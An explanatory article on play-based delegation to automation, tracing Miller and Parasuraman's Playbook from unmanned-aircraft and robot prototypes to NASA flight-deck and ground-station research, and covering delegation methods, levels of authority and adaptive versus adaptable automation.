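# Play-based delegation to automation, from Playbook interfaces to NASA flight-deck and ground-station prototypes

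## What is play-based delegation?

In play-based delegation, a person directs automation by calling a named, predefined plan, or "play", and the automation works out whatever the plan leaves open. The person can add as much or as little instruction as the situation allows and remains responsible for the outcome. Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher at the Minneapolis firm Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman developed the idea with colleagues for teams of unmanned aircraft. NASA later applied it to airline flight.

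A simulated emergency at NASA's Ames Research Center illustrates play-based delegation. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes a ground station from which one operator follows up to 30 airliners and helps their pilots when something goes wrong. If a passenger falls critically ill, the operator selects "Medical Emergency", one of 13 plays. This starts a program that ranks the airports within reach, using preset weights that favour medical care and arrival time over other factors. A checklist also appears, with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. In the published example, the program ranked Cheyenne first, with a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was farther from the airport. The operator can accept Cheyenne, look at other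 airports, or change the weights and run the ranking again. Once the operator and pilot agree, the operator sends the new route to the aircraft.

To do the same job by hand, the operator would look up weather, runways and hospitals for each candidate airport and draw a route, while as many as 29 other aircraft waited. Under full automation, software would pick the airport and send the route, and the operator would find out afterwards. With the play, the operator decides that this is a medical emergency, the software finds and compares airports, and the operator decides that Cheyenne is acceptable.

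### The sports metaphor

The name comes from team sports. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) compared a person in charge of several unmanned vehicles to a quarterback or team captain, who is too busy playing to direct every teammate's every move and calls a play instead. The players have all learned the play's purpose and moves, so one short call starts a complicated manoeuvre.

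The "Hail Mary" pass in American football, an example from Miller's *Trust and Delegation* (2014), shows how much a play fixes and how much it leaves open. Many players run as far downfield as they can, and the quarterback throws to one of them, hoping to gain a lot of ground at once. It is still a Hail Mary regardless of how many players run, which paths they take, which of them the quarterback chooses, or when he chooses. A running play is not a Hail Mary, even if it gains the same ground. A play therefore permits more than a script, which lays down each step, and less than a bare goal, which would allow any method that works. The captain can also narrow the play by telling four particular players which patterns to run, or create a new one by having the team line up for a Hail Mary, then fake the pass and run.

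A pilot might similarly tell an unmanned wingman to "Reconnoiter" and name an area. In the scheme of Miller and colleagues, calling that play authorises the aircraft to perform any variation of the subtasks under that heading, with the automation choosing the path and speed. The command takes only a moment to give, but a pilot who gives no further instructions doesn't control the path. Miller and colleagues likened the choice of how much to specify to the choice between calling a play on a basketball court, calling one during a time-out and working out new plays in the locker room between games. This kind of delegation depends on a hierarchy of tasks that the person and the planning software share, known as the shared task model.

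The metaphor is based on how people delegate work to one another. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a relationship in which the supervisor keeps overall responsibility for the work and the authority that goes with it. The subordinate must know the field well, and the supervisor must know the subordinate's limits and give closer instructions where there is doubt. Both need a common language for tasks, goals and constraints. Each act of delegation gives the subordinate a range of authority to act within, and the wider that range, the less work remains for the supervisor. The supervisor can therefore save work only by handing over some decisions.

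Miller pointed out in 2014 that the sports metaphor overstates how much background knowledge machines share with people. A captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, even though shooting them might help the play succeed, because the players share the rules of football and of the society around it. Miller calls this unspoken background a "backplane". A machine has only as much of it as engineers have built in, such as a rule that returns a drone to a set point when it loses its control signal. A terse command may therefore be less safe when given to a computer than to a human teammate.

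### The basic concepts

Calling plays is a form of *supervisory control*. *Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) uses this term for a person's control of automation that is itself controlling a changing system at a lower level. The person sets the goals, monitors the system, and steps in when something goes wrong. A pilot exercises supervisory control when entering an altitude into the autopilot and watching the aircraft hold it, but not when flying by hand.

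The *level of automation* is how much control or authority the automation has over a task. A diversion program at a low level might list the airports within reach. At a higher level it would rank them, and at a still higher level it would send a route to the aircraft unless somebody objected. In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) proposed treating a level as a pattern of roles and authorisations attached to particular tasks. On that view, calling NASA's ground station "highly automated" says little without adding that the program is allowed to rank airports and a person approves the choice.

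A related measure is how detailed the person's commands have to be, which the National Academies call granularity of control. They divide it into four grades. With a surveillance drone, for example, manual control means the operator steers it. Under programmable control, the operator enters every parameter of the task, such as each waypoint, altitude and speed. Under Playbook control, the operator picks a preset but adjustable behaviour, such as "watch this road". At the last grade, the operator gives only a high-level goal, such as finding out whether a convoy has left, and the system chooses the behaviour.

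Automation also differs in who can change the division of work while it is running. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the US Army, distinguishes three types. In *static automation* the division stays fixed. An autopilot, for example, does the same share of the flying however busy the pilot is, until the pilot switches it off. In *adaptable automation* the person changes the division, as when a pilot hands over more tasks before a difficult phase of flight. In *adaptive automation* the machine changes it. It might take over tasks when eye tracking or an electroencephalogram suggests the pilot is overloaded, and hand some back when the pilot has too little to do. Plays are adaptable automation, because the person decides when to call one and how much detail to add.

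*Workload* is the mental demand that a task makes on a person, and researchers often measure it with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. A ground operator with three aircraft diverting at once has a high workload. Vogl and colleagues note that the boredom and monotony of a very low workload can also degrade performance.

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. An operator has it if they see a storm on the map, understand that it is moving toward a flight's destination, and expect that the flight will soon need another airport.

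*Complacency* is relying on automation so heavily that a person stops checking it. An operator who has seen the program's first choice prove sound twenty times may accept the twenty-first without noticing that it is based on an old weather report. The habit comes from good experience, so it is hardest to resist with automation that seldom fails.

### The problem that plays were meant to solve

One person cannot continuously steer several unmanned aircraft at once by joystick, because doing so demands too much attention. In 2002 Miller and colleagues reported that the unmanned aircraft then flying in Afghanistan, generally alone, were said to need four to five human controllers each. Every controller was fully occupied with low-level control, often by joystick, of the aircraft, its sensors or its other systems. Meanwhile, the US defence research agency DARPA set up its Mixed Initiative Control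 of Automata program to show one person controlling five or more unmanned combat aircraft in a realistic simulation. Controlling five would cut the labour per aircraft by a factor of 20 to 25.

Adding automation, the obvious remedy, creates problems of its own. Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017) listed several in *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*. Automation is brittle, meaning that it works well over a range of situations but needs a person at the limits of that range. It is often opaque, and people trust it too much or too little. It also leaves them "out of the loop", so they are slower to notice and understand when something is wrong. Automation therefore tends to improve performance when it works and make recovery worse when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

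The National Academies cite the "automation conundrum", human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's argument that the more reliable and robust automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to have the information they need to take over. Parasuraman and Miller (2006) pointed out in *Delegation Interfaces for Human Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that automation raises workload and the need for training in some circumstances.

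Plays were meant to keep the operator involved without making them do everything. The operator chooses the plan, may shape and review it, and watches its progress against a known intention. In 2002 Miller and colleagues predicted that this would improve situation awareness, balance workload and lead people to use automation more accurately. They acknowledged that they did not yet have a simulation with human participants that was rich enough to test these predictions.

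Another objection to the proposal, which does not depend on any experiment, is that managing automation is itself work. Vogl and colleagues observe that adaptable automation gives the pilot an extra task, which can intrude just when the pilot is already overtaxed. Adaptive automation spares the pilot that task, but then the machine decides who does what. Advocates of play-based delegation answer that even a busy person can hand over a task if doing so takes only a word or a click. Measurements would have to show whether delegation stays that easy once the operator also has to pick the right play, adjust it and check the result.

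### From tasking interfaces to NASA's simulators

The idea first appeared as "tasking interfaces" for uninhabited combat aircraft, which Miller, Michael Pelican and Robert Goldman presented at a 1999 conference on intelligent user interfaces. A second paper followed in 2000 with the subtitle "Keeping the Operator in Control". A grant from the engineering company Honeywell funded the first formulation of the Playbook concept and its prototype, a ground-based mission-planning tool. DARPA then funded further work. By the mid-2000s, prototypes existed for mobile robots, for mixed teams of unmanned vehicles, and for RoboFlag, a capture-the-flag game between teams of robots. Miller's 2007 article with Parasuraman, in the journal *Human Factors*, made the general case for delegation, using a Playbook for unmanned aircraft as its worked example. In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple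 Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), Miller, Draper and colleagues were still trying to give operators all the flexibility that a human supervisor has with human subordinates.

NASA's interest in plays grew out of its research on airline cockpits. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, recounts that computers had already made the navigator unnecessary and, together with more reliable aircraft, the flight engineer. Airlines were interested in flying with fewer than two pilots because crews are expensive, and NASA studied whether automation and a helper on the ground could safely take over the missing pilot's work.

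In July 2016, Shively, Brandt and colleagues' *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)* presented a plan for such flights built on "human-autonomy teaming", NASA's name for designing automation to work with people as a teammate. In 2017, Ho, Johnson and colleagues described software for a ground operator who supports many aircraft, each with a single pilot, in *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station*. They defined a play as a plan that combines goals, tasks and a division of the tasks suited to a particular situation, which adds to the football version an explicit statement of who does what. They hoped good teaming would raise trust and reliance, which would in turn lower workload and improve performance. Brandt and colleagues' study of the ground station, with four airline dispatchers and two pilots, is part of the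 same line of work and also took place in simulation.

By March 2018 the reasoning extended beyond reduced crews. *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018), a NASA workshop presentation, argued that the jobs of dispatcher, pilot and air traffic controller could not be fully automated for the foreseeable future, and that a person would have to step in whenever the automation neared its limits.

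### NASA's other Playbook

NASA Ames also has a program called Playbook, a planning and scheduling tool for astronauts that is unrelated to play-calling. On long missions far from Earth, signals will take too long for planners on the ground to manage the crew's day in real time, so crews will have to draw up their own timelines. Marquez (2025), in *Crew Autonomy Through Self-Scheduling*, reported on tests of the tool in HERA, a NASA habitat where volunteers live through simulated missions; in one series the crew scheduled almost 20 percent of the mission themselves. The software can propose a correction when a timeline breaks a rule and highlight times when an activity should not be scheduled. Crews use it to arrange their own work, whereas Miller and Parasuraman's Playbook, whose name is a trademark of SIFT, is for delegating work to machines.

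## How does a Playbook turn a short command into a full plan?

A Playbook can work from a short command because engineers have already outlined most of the plan. They record which tasks the vehicles can perform, which smaller tasks make up each one, and what order they come in. The operator's command selects one part of that outline, and planning software fills in the rest. The design that Miller and colleagues published in 2002 consists of a user interface, a shared task model, a planner, an event handler and a set of control algorithms.

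### From the screen to the aircraft

The operator works directly only with the user interface, which turns clicks and menu choices into entries in the task model and displays the plan as it grows. In the prototype for unmanned combat aircraft, which grew out of Honeywell's simulations of several uninhabited F-16s, the plan took up the top half of the screen. Below it were the available aircraft, the aircraft already chosen, a terrain map and a row of buttons. When an operator picks "target" from a menu and then clicks on the map, the software stores that point as the target.

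The shared task model is data that the interface and the planner both use. It holds the operator's choices as selected tasks and filled-in values, which the planner reads. The model lists what the vehicles do, such as taking off or attacking a target, whereas a traditional human-factors task analysis lists what the person does. Miller and colleagues designed it this way because the operator uses the model to give orders. The same model can serve quite different interfaces, including a detailed one for planning on the ground and a sparse one for a pilot calling a play in flight.

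The planner, which Miller and colleagues call the Mission Analysis Component, receives whatever part of the plan the operator has specified. It checks whether the vehicles could carry out that part with the fuel, time and other resources available, and fills in the missing steps if the operator wants. It may use a specialised tool, such as a route planner, for some of this work. It returns either a plan detailed enough to execute or an explanation of why it could not produce one within the operator's instructions. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, reports that the planner in the Playbooks of the time could usually develop any plan that met the operator's constraints, and then submitted it for approval before or during execution. Other levels of authority are possible, but those Playbooks mostly did not use them.

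Once the operator has an acceptable plan, the event handler adjusts it from moment to moment while the vehicles carry it out. It sends instructions to the control algorithms, the ordinary software that operates the aircraft and its sensors.

The event handler is separate because nobody can settle every detail of a flight in advance. Miller and colleagues imagine a plan that calls for a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16. The need for that setting becomes clear only a fraction of a second beforehand, so such a detailed plan would be out of date before takeoff. The planner therefore stops at the level of detail that the event handler accepts. The operator usually gives a much less detailed command, perhaps "move to this position", and has no reason to think about flaps.

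The architecture diagram labels the planner's output "provably correct plans". Such a proof can cover only the limits engineers put into the model. A plan that respects the recorded fuel supplies can still fail because of a hazard the model omits, and the robot prototype described below had this kind of problem.

### Breaking a task into smaller tasks

The planner uses hierarchical task network planning. Course slides from UMBC (2010) explain it with a recipe for travelling by air: buy a ticket, travel to the local airport, fly to the remote airport, and travel from there to the final destination. The planner replaces the abstract task "fly there" with these four steps, then breaks each step into smaller ones until only actions it can execute directly remain. It might first expand "travel to the local airport" into a train journey, then go back and try a taxi if the train would arrive too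 late.

The Playbook planner combines this technique with constraint propagation, working out how each choice limits later ones. If the operator assigns the only long-range aircraft to one job, the planner rules out any option that needs a long-range aircraft for another job.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the task model with a small hypothetical example. The top-level task, "Perform Mission", has three alternatives: Combat Air Patrol, Air Attack and Ground Attack. A Ground Attack must contain an ingress (the flight to the target area), an attack on the target and an egress (the flight out). It may also include defence suppression, which means disabling or distracting the enemy's air defences with at least one of artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The ingress begins with takeoff, after which the aircraft may assemble before flying to the objective.

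Ground Attack is a template in the same way as the Hail Mary pass, because this structure leaves three kinds of choice open:

- whether to include the optional tasks, such as assembling after takeoff;
- which method to use where several would do, such as a decoy or artillery;
- what values to give the tasks, such as the location of the objective.

One of Miller's examples from 2005 shows why open choices are useful. The play "Overfly Target" sends an aircraft with a suitable sensor past a target to collect images. One of its subtasks, "Achieve Airborne", usually means obtaining an aircraft and having it take off, but requisitioning one already in flight would also work. A script that began with a takeoff would rule out the second method, even if a suitable aircraft were already circling near the target.

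When the operator opens the ingress task to add detail, the software displays a blank template of what an ingress can include, rather than a default ingress to edit.

The operator still has to make some choices. Miller and colleagues compare the system to pilots in a briefing room, whose commander cannot simply tell them to fly a mission. The operator must specify enough of the plan for the software to work out the rest, and how much is enough depends on the software's capability. The designers also required the operator to make certain choices that the planner might have been able to make itself. For example, the operator must choose the target to attack, even when delegating nearly everything else.

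### The Airfield Denial example

The combat-aircraft prototype opened with three top-level plays: Interdiction, Airfield Denial, and Suppress Enemy Air Defenses. Airfield Denial is an attack meant to stop the enemy from using an airfield.

The operator begins by clicking on "Airfield Denial". A menu offers "Plan this Task", which hands the task to the planner, and an option to choose the task and add more detail. The menu also lists optional subtasks, which the planner draws from the play library, leaving out any that are not currently feasible. The task model already gives the software the outline of the mission: ingress, attack and egress, possibly with a task to suppress air defences before or during the attack.

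The operator must then supply four items:

1. a target;
2. a home base;
3. a staging point, where the aircraft gather before the attack;
4. a rendezvous point, where they meet.

Choosing any of these from the menu activates the terrain map, so the operator can click on it to mark the place. The operator can also drag particular aircraft into the plan or let the planner choose them.

At this point the operator can press "Finish Plan", and the planner fills in the rest of the mission plan. It chooses among feasible completions based on how they use resources, and the interface displays the planner's decisions so that the operator can revise the plan. A "Show Schedule" button produces a timeline of what each aircraft will do.

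An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, can keep adding detail first. Opening the ingress task brings up a choice between flying in formation and flying dispersed, and opening its subtasks brings up others, such as altitude limits on takeoff. The operator can also specify only part of the plan in detail, for instance by fixing the route in and letting the planner work out the route home.

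Miller's *Delegation Architectures* reports that, in extreme cases, an operator could use the prototype to create a viable Airfield Denial plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. He does not list them, but the play and its four required items make five. He thought better planning software could reduce the number further. The count does not include the time an operator would spend deciding where to put the staging point or checking the finished plan. It also does not show whether a plan made with five selections would be as good as one made with fifty.

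The planner must follow the operator's specifications. If the aircraft cannot carry enough fuel to reach the chosen target and return, the planner may not substitute a nearer target or silently drop the instruction. It reports the problem, and the operator must then change the plan, perhaps by choosing a different target or aircraft. Because the planner keeps checking while the operator builds the plan, it can also grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible, so the operator doesn't waste effort on them.

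These checks took place before the mission. In a real-time version, Miller wrote, the planner would also have to monitor the flight and report when equipment failure, headwinds or enemy countermeasures had made the operator's plan unworkable. It would also need information about the aircraft's current state. If a drone is already in a holding pattern when the operator calls Airfield Denial, the takeoff in the ingress template is unnecessary, and the software has to remove it or mark it as done. Miller described this as a challenge his team was still working on. The prototype also didn't let operators create new top-level plays, although the designers intended to allow it.

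DARPA's mixed-initiative control programme funded the next stage, in which Miller and colleagues were extending the Playbook from planning a mission to monitoring and controlling the aircraft in flight. They were also deciding how deep the task model should go and which groups of tasks should have their own short names.

### A Playbook for mobile robots

*Coordinated Deployment of Multiple, Heterogeneous Robots* (Simmons, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2000) describes another early prototype, which ran on real robots. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Honeywell built it for a DARPA programme on small robots for urban warfare. It was meant for a soldier who needed to send several robots to positions inside a building, perhaps to watch for intruders or relay radio signals, without steering any of them.

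The system had three plays for getting a team into position. In a group deployment, all the robots go to the nearest location, one stays there, and the rest move on to the next. In a wave deployment, one robot goes to the first location, then advances to the second while another robot takes its place, and so on until every position has a robot. In a leap-frog deployment, each robot travels past the ones already in position to the next empty location.

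The user picked a play, marked the locations on a map, and chose either "Execute" or "Tailor". With "Execute", the planner, called MACBeth, completed the plan and sent it off at once. With "Tailor", it generated a plan that the user could modify. If the user had not said which robot should go where, MACBeth obtained the expected length and time of each route from the navigation software and chose the most efficient assignment. Simmons and colleagues also wanted the planner to flag impossible requests, such as an order to map an area too large to cover in the time allowed, before working out any details.

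MACBeth sent its plan to an "executive", which did much the same job as the event handler in the aircraft design. The executive started each task when its conditions were met and reported back to the planner and the user's screen as tasks finished or failed. Because it received every level of the task hierarchy, it could cancel a whole branch of the plan with one command and fill in details that the planner had left abstract.

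The basic deployment strategies treated each robot as a point with no size, so a group deployment plan sent several robots to exactly the same spot, and a leap-frog plan sent robots through one another in narrow corridors. Collision avoidance kept them from crashing, but their movement could be inefficient. The designers therefore added rules to the executive, the software below the planner. In a group deployment, it staggered the robots' starts and spaced out their destinations along a line. In a leap-frog deployment, robots already in position moved aside as another approached, then returned when it had passed.

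In a typical test, four robots of different makes travelled together from the laboratory to a corridor junction. Two then leap-frogged to their positions while the other two deployed as a group. The operation took three to four minutes, and the robots travelled about 50 metres on average. Simmons and colleagues judged the strategies effective and, by the end of testing, quite robust. They reported no failure count and did not compare the Playbook with another way of controlling the robots. The tests show that a Playbook could coordinate real robots, but they are weak evidence for the claim that the project validated rapid tasking with minimal user input, because nobody measured how quickly or accurately users could give the orders.

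### Five ways to give an instruction

An operator who calls Airfield Denial and marks a staging point has given two kinds of instruction, a plan to follow and a condition the plan must meet. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes five delegation methods, which a supervisor can combine, and what each requires of the subordinate. The orders in the table are examples, and the last column gives the state of the prototypes Miller describes.

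| Method | Example of an order | Subordinate's duty | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Put that airfield out of use." | Achieve the goal by any available means, or report that it is impossible. | Not implemented |
| Plan | "Fly an Airfield Denial mission." | Follow the plan if possible, whatever the outcome, or report that it is impossible. | Implemented in the Playbook |
| Things to avoid | "Do not fly through this valley." | Avoid them if possible, and report if not. | Not implemented |
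| Things to achieve | "Use this staging point." | Achieve them if possible, and report if not. | Implemented in the Playbook |
| Policy | "Reconnaissance traffic matters most." | Get the most value under the stated priorities. | Implemented in a separate system for military communications |

A subordinate's responsibility depends on whether it is given a goal or a plan. If its goal is to put an airfield out of use, it must achieve that result but may choose a method the supervisor never thought of. A subordinate ordered to fly an Airfield Denial mission is responsible only for flying the mission properly, even if the runway is back in service the next morning. The supervisor who chose the plan is responsible for whether it was the right one.

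The Playbook could not take goals as orders because its task model contained only tasks and left their purposes implicit. Miller expected that linking goals and plans in a single hierarchy, along with changes to the interface and the planner, would solve the problem. He thought it would be easier to let operators specify things to avoid, since that might need only a new control in the interface and a planner that followed these restrictions. Miller and colleagues had already listed the ability to prohibit tasks and resources as a requirement for a Playbook interface in 2002, but the prototypes did not yet meet it. To keep the aircraft out of a valley, an operator would have had to specify waypoints around it.

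### Delegation by policy

The other four methods require the supervisor to have a particular action or result in mind. Commanders sometimes have to give instructions long in advance, for situations nobody can foresee in detail. A policy covers these cases by assigning values to different outcomes, and the software then picks the outcome with the highest value.

Miller describes a policy system for allocating bandwidth on a battlefield network. A commander writes rules that assign an importance value to each kind of information request. A rule can refer to who is asking, where the information comes from, where it is going, and what it contains. The software compares each incoming request with the rules in order, and the first rule that matches sets the request's value. An automated resource manager then uses these values to decide what to send.

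Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a commander writes these rules:

1. Weather data for the reconnaissance unit: 0.8.
2. Any other weather data: 0.2.
3. Everything else: 0.1.

Miller puts the most specific rules at the top because the order matters. If rules 1 and 2 were swapped, the reconnaissance unit's request would match the general weather rule first and receive only 0.2.

Three requests now arrive. The reconnaissance unit wants a weather picture (worth 0.8), a supply depot wants a forecast (0.2), and an office wants to send a routine message (0.1). The network can carry either the picture alone or the two smaller items together. The smaller items are worth 0.3 combined, so the software sends the picture.

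The system can also give an imperfect delivery part of the value. Suppose a slightly older weather picture uses less of the network and satisfies 90 percent of the reconnaissance unit's request. It is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and it leaves room for the depot's forecast. Together they are worth 0.72 + 0.2 = 0.92, more than the 0.8 for the perfect picture alone, so the software sends both.

The commander has not chosen either delivery. That saves a lot of work when requests arrive faster than anyone could read them, but the result depends on what the commander thought of when writing the rules. In this example, a message reporting wounded soldiers would fall under "everything else" and receive 0.1, the same as routine office traffic.

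Policies from several people can apply to the same request. If a junior commander gives it 0.7 and a superior gives it 0.5, the system can average the two and use 0.6, treat the superior's figure as a ceiling and use 0.5, or treat it as a floor and keep 0.7. Miller and others used a similar approach in a tool for airline dispatchers, where the competing interests included passengers, crew scheduling, maintenance, marketing and finance.

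No system had yet combined policy with the other four methods, but Miller thought they would fit together because specific orders already imply priorities. A commander who orders an Airfield Denial mission and considers it the most important task under way has in effect decided that it gets aircraft, fuel and bandwidth first. Miller expected specific instructions to get commanders closer to the result they wanted in most cases, but he wanted to keep policies available for unexpected and unfamiliar situations.

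## How does an operator choose how much to delegate?

The five delegation methods differ in the kind of instruction a supervisor gives, but an operator must also decide how much to delegate. Miller argued in 2005 that this involves three separate choices, which he illustrated with a travel assistant. First, the boss can just say "Get me to LAX on Monday", or can also name the booking site and ask for a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. Second, the boss can insist on approving every booking, or expect a finished itinerary and tickets. Third, the boss can let the assistant spend $5,000 without asking, or require a check on anything over $100.

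Miller described delegation in terms of three levels. The *level of abstraction* is how high-level the delegated task is, the *level of authority* is how freely the subordinate may act on it, and the *level of aggregation* is how many resources the subordinate may use. In his account, raising any of the three makes a system more automated.

### From one scale to three dimensions

The best-known earlier scheme is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 while studying underwater robots. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the short version that most researchers use. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto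 the action, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

Miller objected that this scale describes the relationship between person and machine but reveals little about the work. Software that adjusts an aircraft's flaps and software that plans its whole mission could both be at level 7. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had partly addressed this in 2000 by dividing the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. The US Army's THAAD missile-defence system, for example, has relatively high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the fourth, where a person controls the action.

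Miller considered the four stages a coarse grouping of tasks and thought a task hierarchy could describe the same work more exactly. For example, a designer could say that the automation decides where to point the sensors and reports its decisions to the operator, instead of calling information acquisition "highly automated". Miller added aggregation because military organisations often define authority by resources as well as by tasks. A full description of delegation therefore includes the task, the resources, and the authority over each.

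When automation varies along several dimensions, it may be impossible to say which of two systems is more automated. One might fly a single drone through an entire mission unsupervised, while another handles ten drones but needs approval for every route. Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank's original scale covered decision-making for "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers stretched it to cover whole systems. Miller (2017) acknowledged the more general problem that any scheme of levels divides a continuous space into blocks, which is also true of his own levels of authority.

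### Seven levels of authority

Miller proposed these levels for Playbooks:

1. Full: the subordinate decides how to do the task and does it, with no duty to report.
2. Inform: the subordinate decides and acts, then reports what it did, but the supervisor cannot intervene.
3. Override: the subordinate goes ahead and keeps the supervisor informed, and the supervisor may step in.
4. Approval: the subordinate submits one or more plans and waits for the supervisor to accept one before carrying it out.
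5. Recommend: the subordinate suggests plans, and the supervisor chooses one and decides who will carry it out.
6. Monitor: the supervisor plans and acts, while the subordinate watches and offers criticism or improvements.
7. None: the supervisor does not delegate the task.

Override authority depends heavily on timing, because the supervisor may notice a mistake too late or may destabilise the system by intervening. Miller suggested that the subordinate might wait for an agreed period before acting, but he acknowledged that his framework did not solve the problem directly.

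Operators would not have to set every level themselves, because some follow from what a person can physically do or from policy. If nobody can inspect individual flight-control commands, the automation must have Full or Inform authority over them. Where the rules of engagement require a person to approve every weapons release, the automation can have at most Approval authority.

A person who keeps the final decision may still make it badly. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants picked the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the software only listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. Other versions ranked the pairings, showed the best three, or showed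 only the best one. The advice was correct 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in another.

Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the plain list did, and they sped up decisions. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the plain list. The effect was stronger at 80 percent reliability, probably because participants had less reason to doubt the software. In Miller's terms, the automation had only Recommend authority, yet its errors still affected people's decisions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo concluded that designers can heavily automate gathering and analyzing information, but should automate decisions only moderately unless they can be sure the automation is reliable.

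### One mission, commanded several ways

The "Overfly Target" play, which sends an aircraft to photograph a target, shows how the dimensions work together. It has four subtasks: Achieve Airborne, Fly-to-Target, Photograph Target and Destage, the closing step. Fly-to-Target breaks down into a series of Fly-to-Waypoint tasks.

The operator can call the whole play and leave the planner to work out every subtask. In principle, the operator could instead order "Achieve Airborne" and let the planner choose an aircraft, then order "Fly-to-Target" and let it work out the route. The most detailed method is to send the aircraft to one waypoint after another. All three could produce the same pictures, but the more detailed methods give the operator more control over the flight and require more commands.

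Authority can also differ between subtasks. Miller gave one possible combination, and the last column of this table applies his definitions to it.

| Subtask | Authority | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve Airborne | Approval | The automation proposes an aircraft and waits for the operator's consent. |
| Fly-to-Target | Full | The automation chooses a route and flies it without reporting. |
| Photograph Target | Recommend | The automation suggests how to take the pictures, and the operator decides how to do it and who does it. |
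| Destage | Inform | The automation completes the step and reports what it did. |

Resources have their own authority settings, separate from those for tasks. In another of Miller's examples, a subordinate has Full authority to use the company's own drone but must ask before using the battalion's. If the operator delegates all of Overfly Target with Full authority and the company's drone is out of fuel, the automation must still ask to use the battalion's.

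The Playbooks of the time had few of these settings. Miller admitted that they had "largely held constant" the authority dimension. They also let the automation use any equipment within its reach, subject to the operator's constraints. An operator could choose between a broad command and a detailed one, but generally could not grant Full authority over the route and Approval authority over the choice of aircraft. Tests of those Playbooks therefore provide evidence about varying abstraction, but little about whether people can set authority well.

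### Should the operator or the machine decide?

The operator changes these settings in adaptable automation, whereas the machine changes them in adaptive automation. In 2007, Miller and Parasuraman expected adaptable automation to improve overall performance, in addition to the improvements in awareness and workload already predicted for plays. That year, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo added that operators who value their manual skill may resent a computer that decides when they need help. An adaptive system can also be hard to predict. If it takes over or returns a task unexpectedly, the operator has to work out what has changed, which can add to the workload the system was meant to reduce.

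The argument for adaptive automation is that choosing how much to delegate adds a task for an operator who may already be overtaxed. Some experiments support letting the machine decide. Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers software that advised on descent paths. The controllers' workload, measured from their pupils and heart rates, was lower when the advice appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

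Parasuraman and colleagues tested another trigger, the operator's own performance. Participants identified targets for a drone, rerouted a ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, the software took over target identification if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes. These participants then detected more changes than those who received the same help regardless of performance. Both kinds of help improved change detection and reduced workload compared with working manually. No participants decided for themselves when to hand over the task, so the experiment cannot show that adaptive automation is better than adaptable automation.

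A trigger based on performance may also work less well in the field. Measuring performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, and adding a task just to measure it would give soldiers more to do. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of adaptive automation in industry, found that this automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. The review also warned that switching based on performance can erode trust if it is opaque or badly timed.

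Evidence for letting operators choose was thinner in 2007. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo reported preliminary signs that delegation helped people supervise several vehicles, but said that nobody had established whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that operators used automation more accurately when it disclosed more about itself, but that letting them choose the amount of disclosure was no better than fixing it. That experiment concerned information rather than delegation, so it does not settle whether choice helps with plays.

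The two approaches can be combined. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggested letting operators decide before a mission, while they have time to think, when the automation should take over. During the mission, the system could ask permission to take a task or announce that it will do so unless overridden. For some safety responses, it could act without asking. These arrangements resemble Miller's levels of authority, applied to dividing up the work. Asking permission still interrupts a busy operator, but answering yes or no is easier than deciding which task to give up.

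### The objection from interdependence

Adaptable and adaptive automation share the assumption that people can divide work into tasks and assign each task to someone. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that this assumption cannot fully account for collaboration, because much of the important work is joint. In a piano duet, for instance, each pianist must play their own part correctly and also keep adjusting to the other.

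Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependence. A *hard* dependence exists when one party cannot do a task without the other, as when a robot needs help to lift something too heavy for it. A *soft* dependence exists when one party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a colleague's warning to watch their step or a remark that it has started to rain. Nobody has to assign these remarks as tasks. Johnson and colleagues think that handling soft dependences well separates great teams from good ones, though they base this on their own observations rather than measurements.

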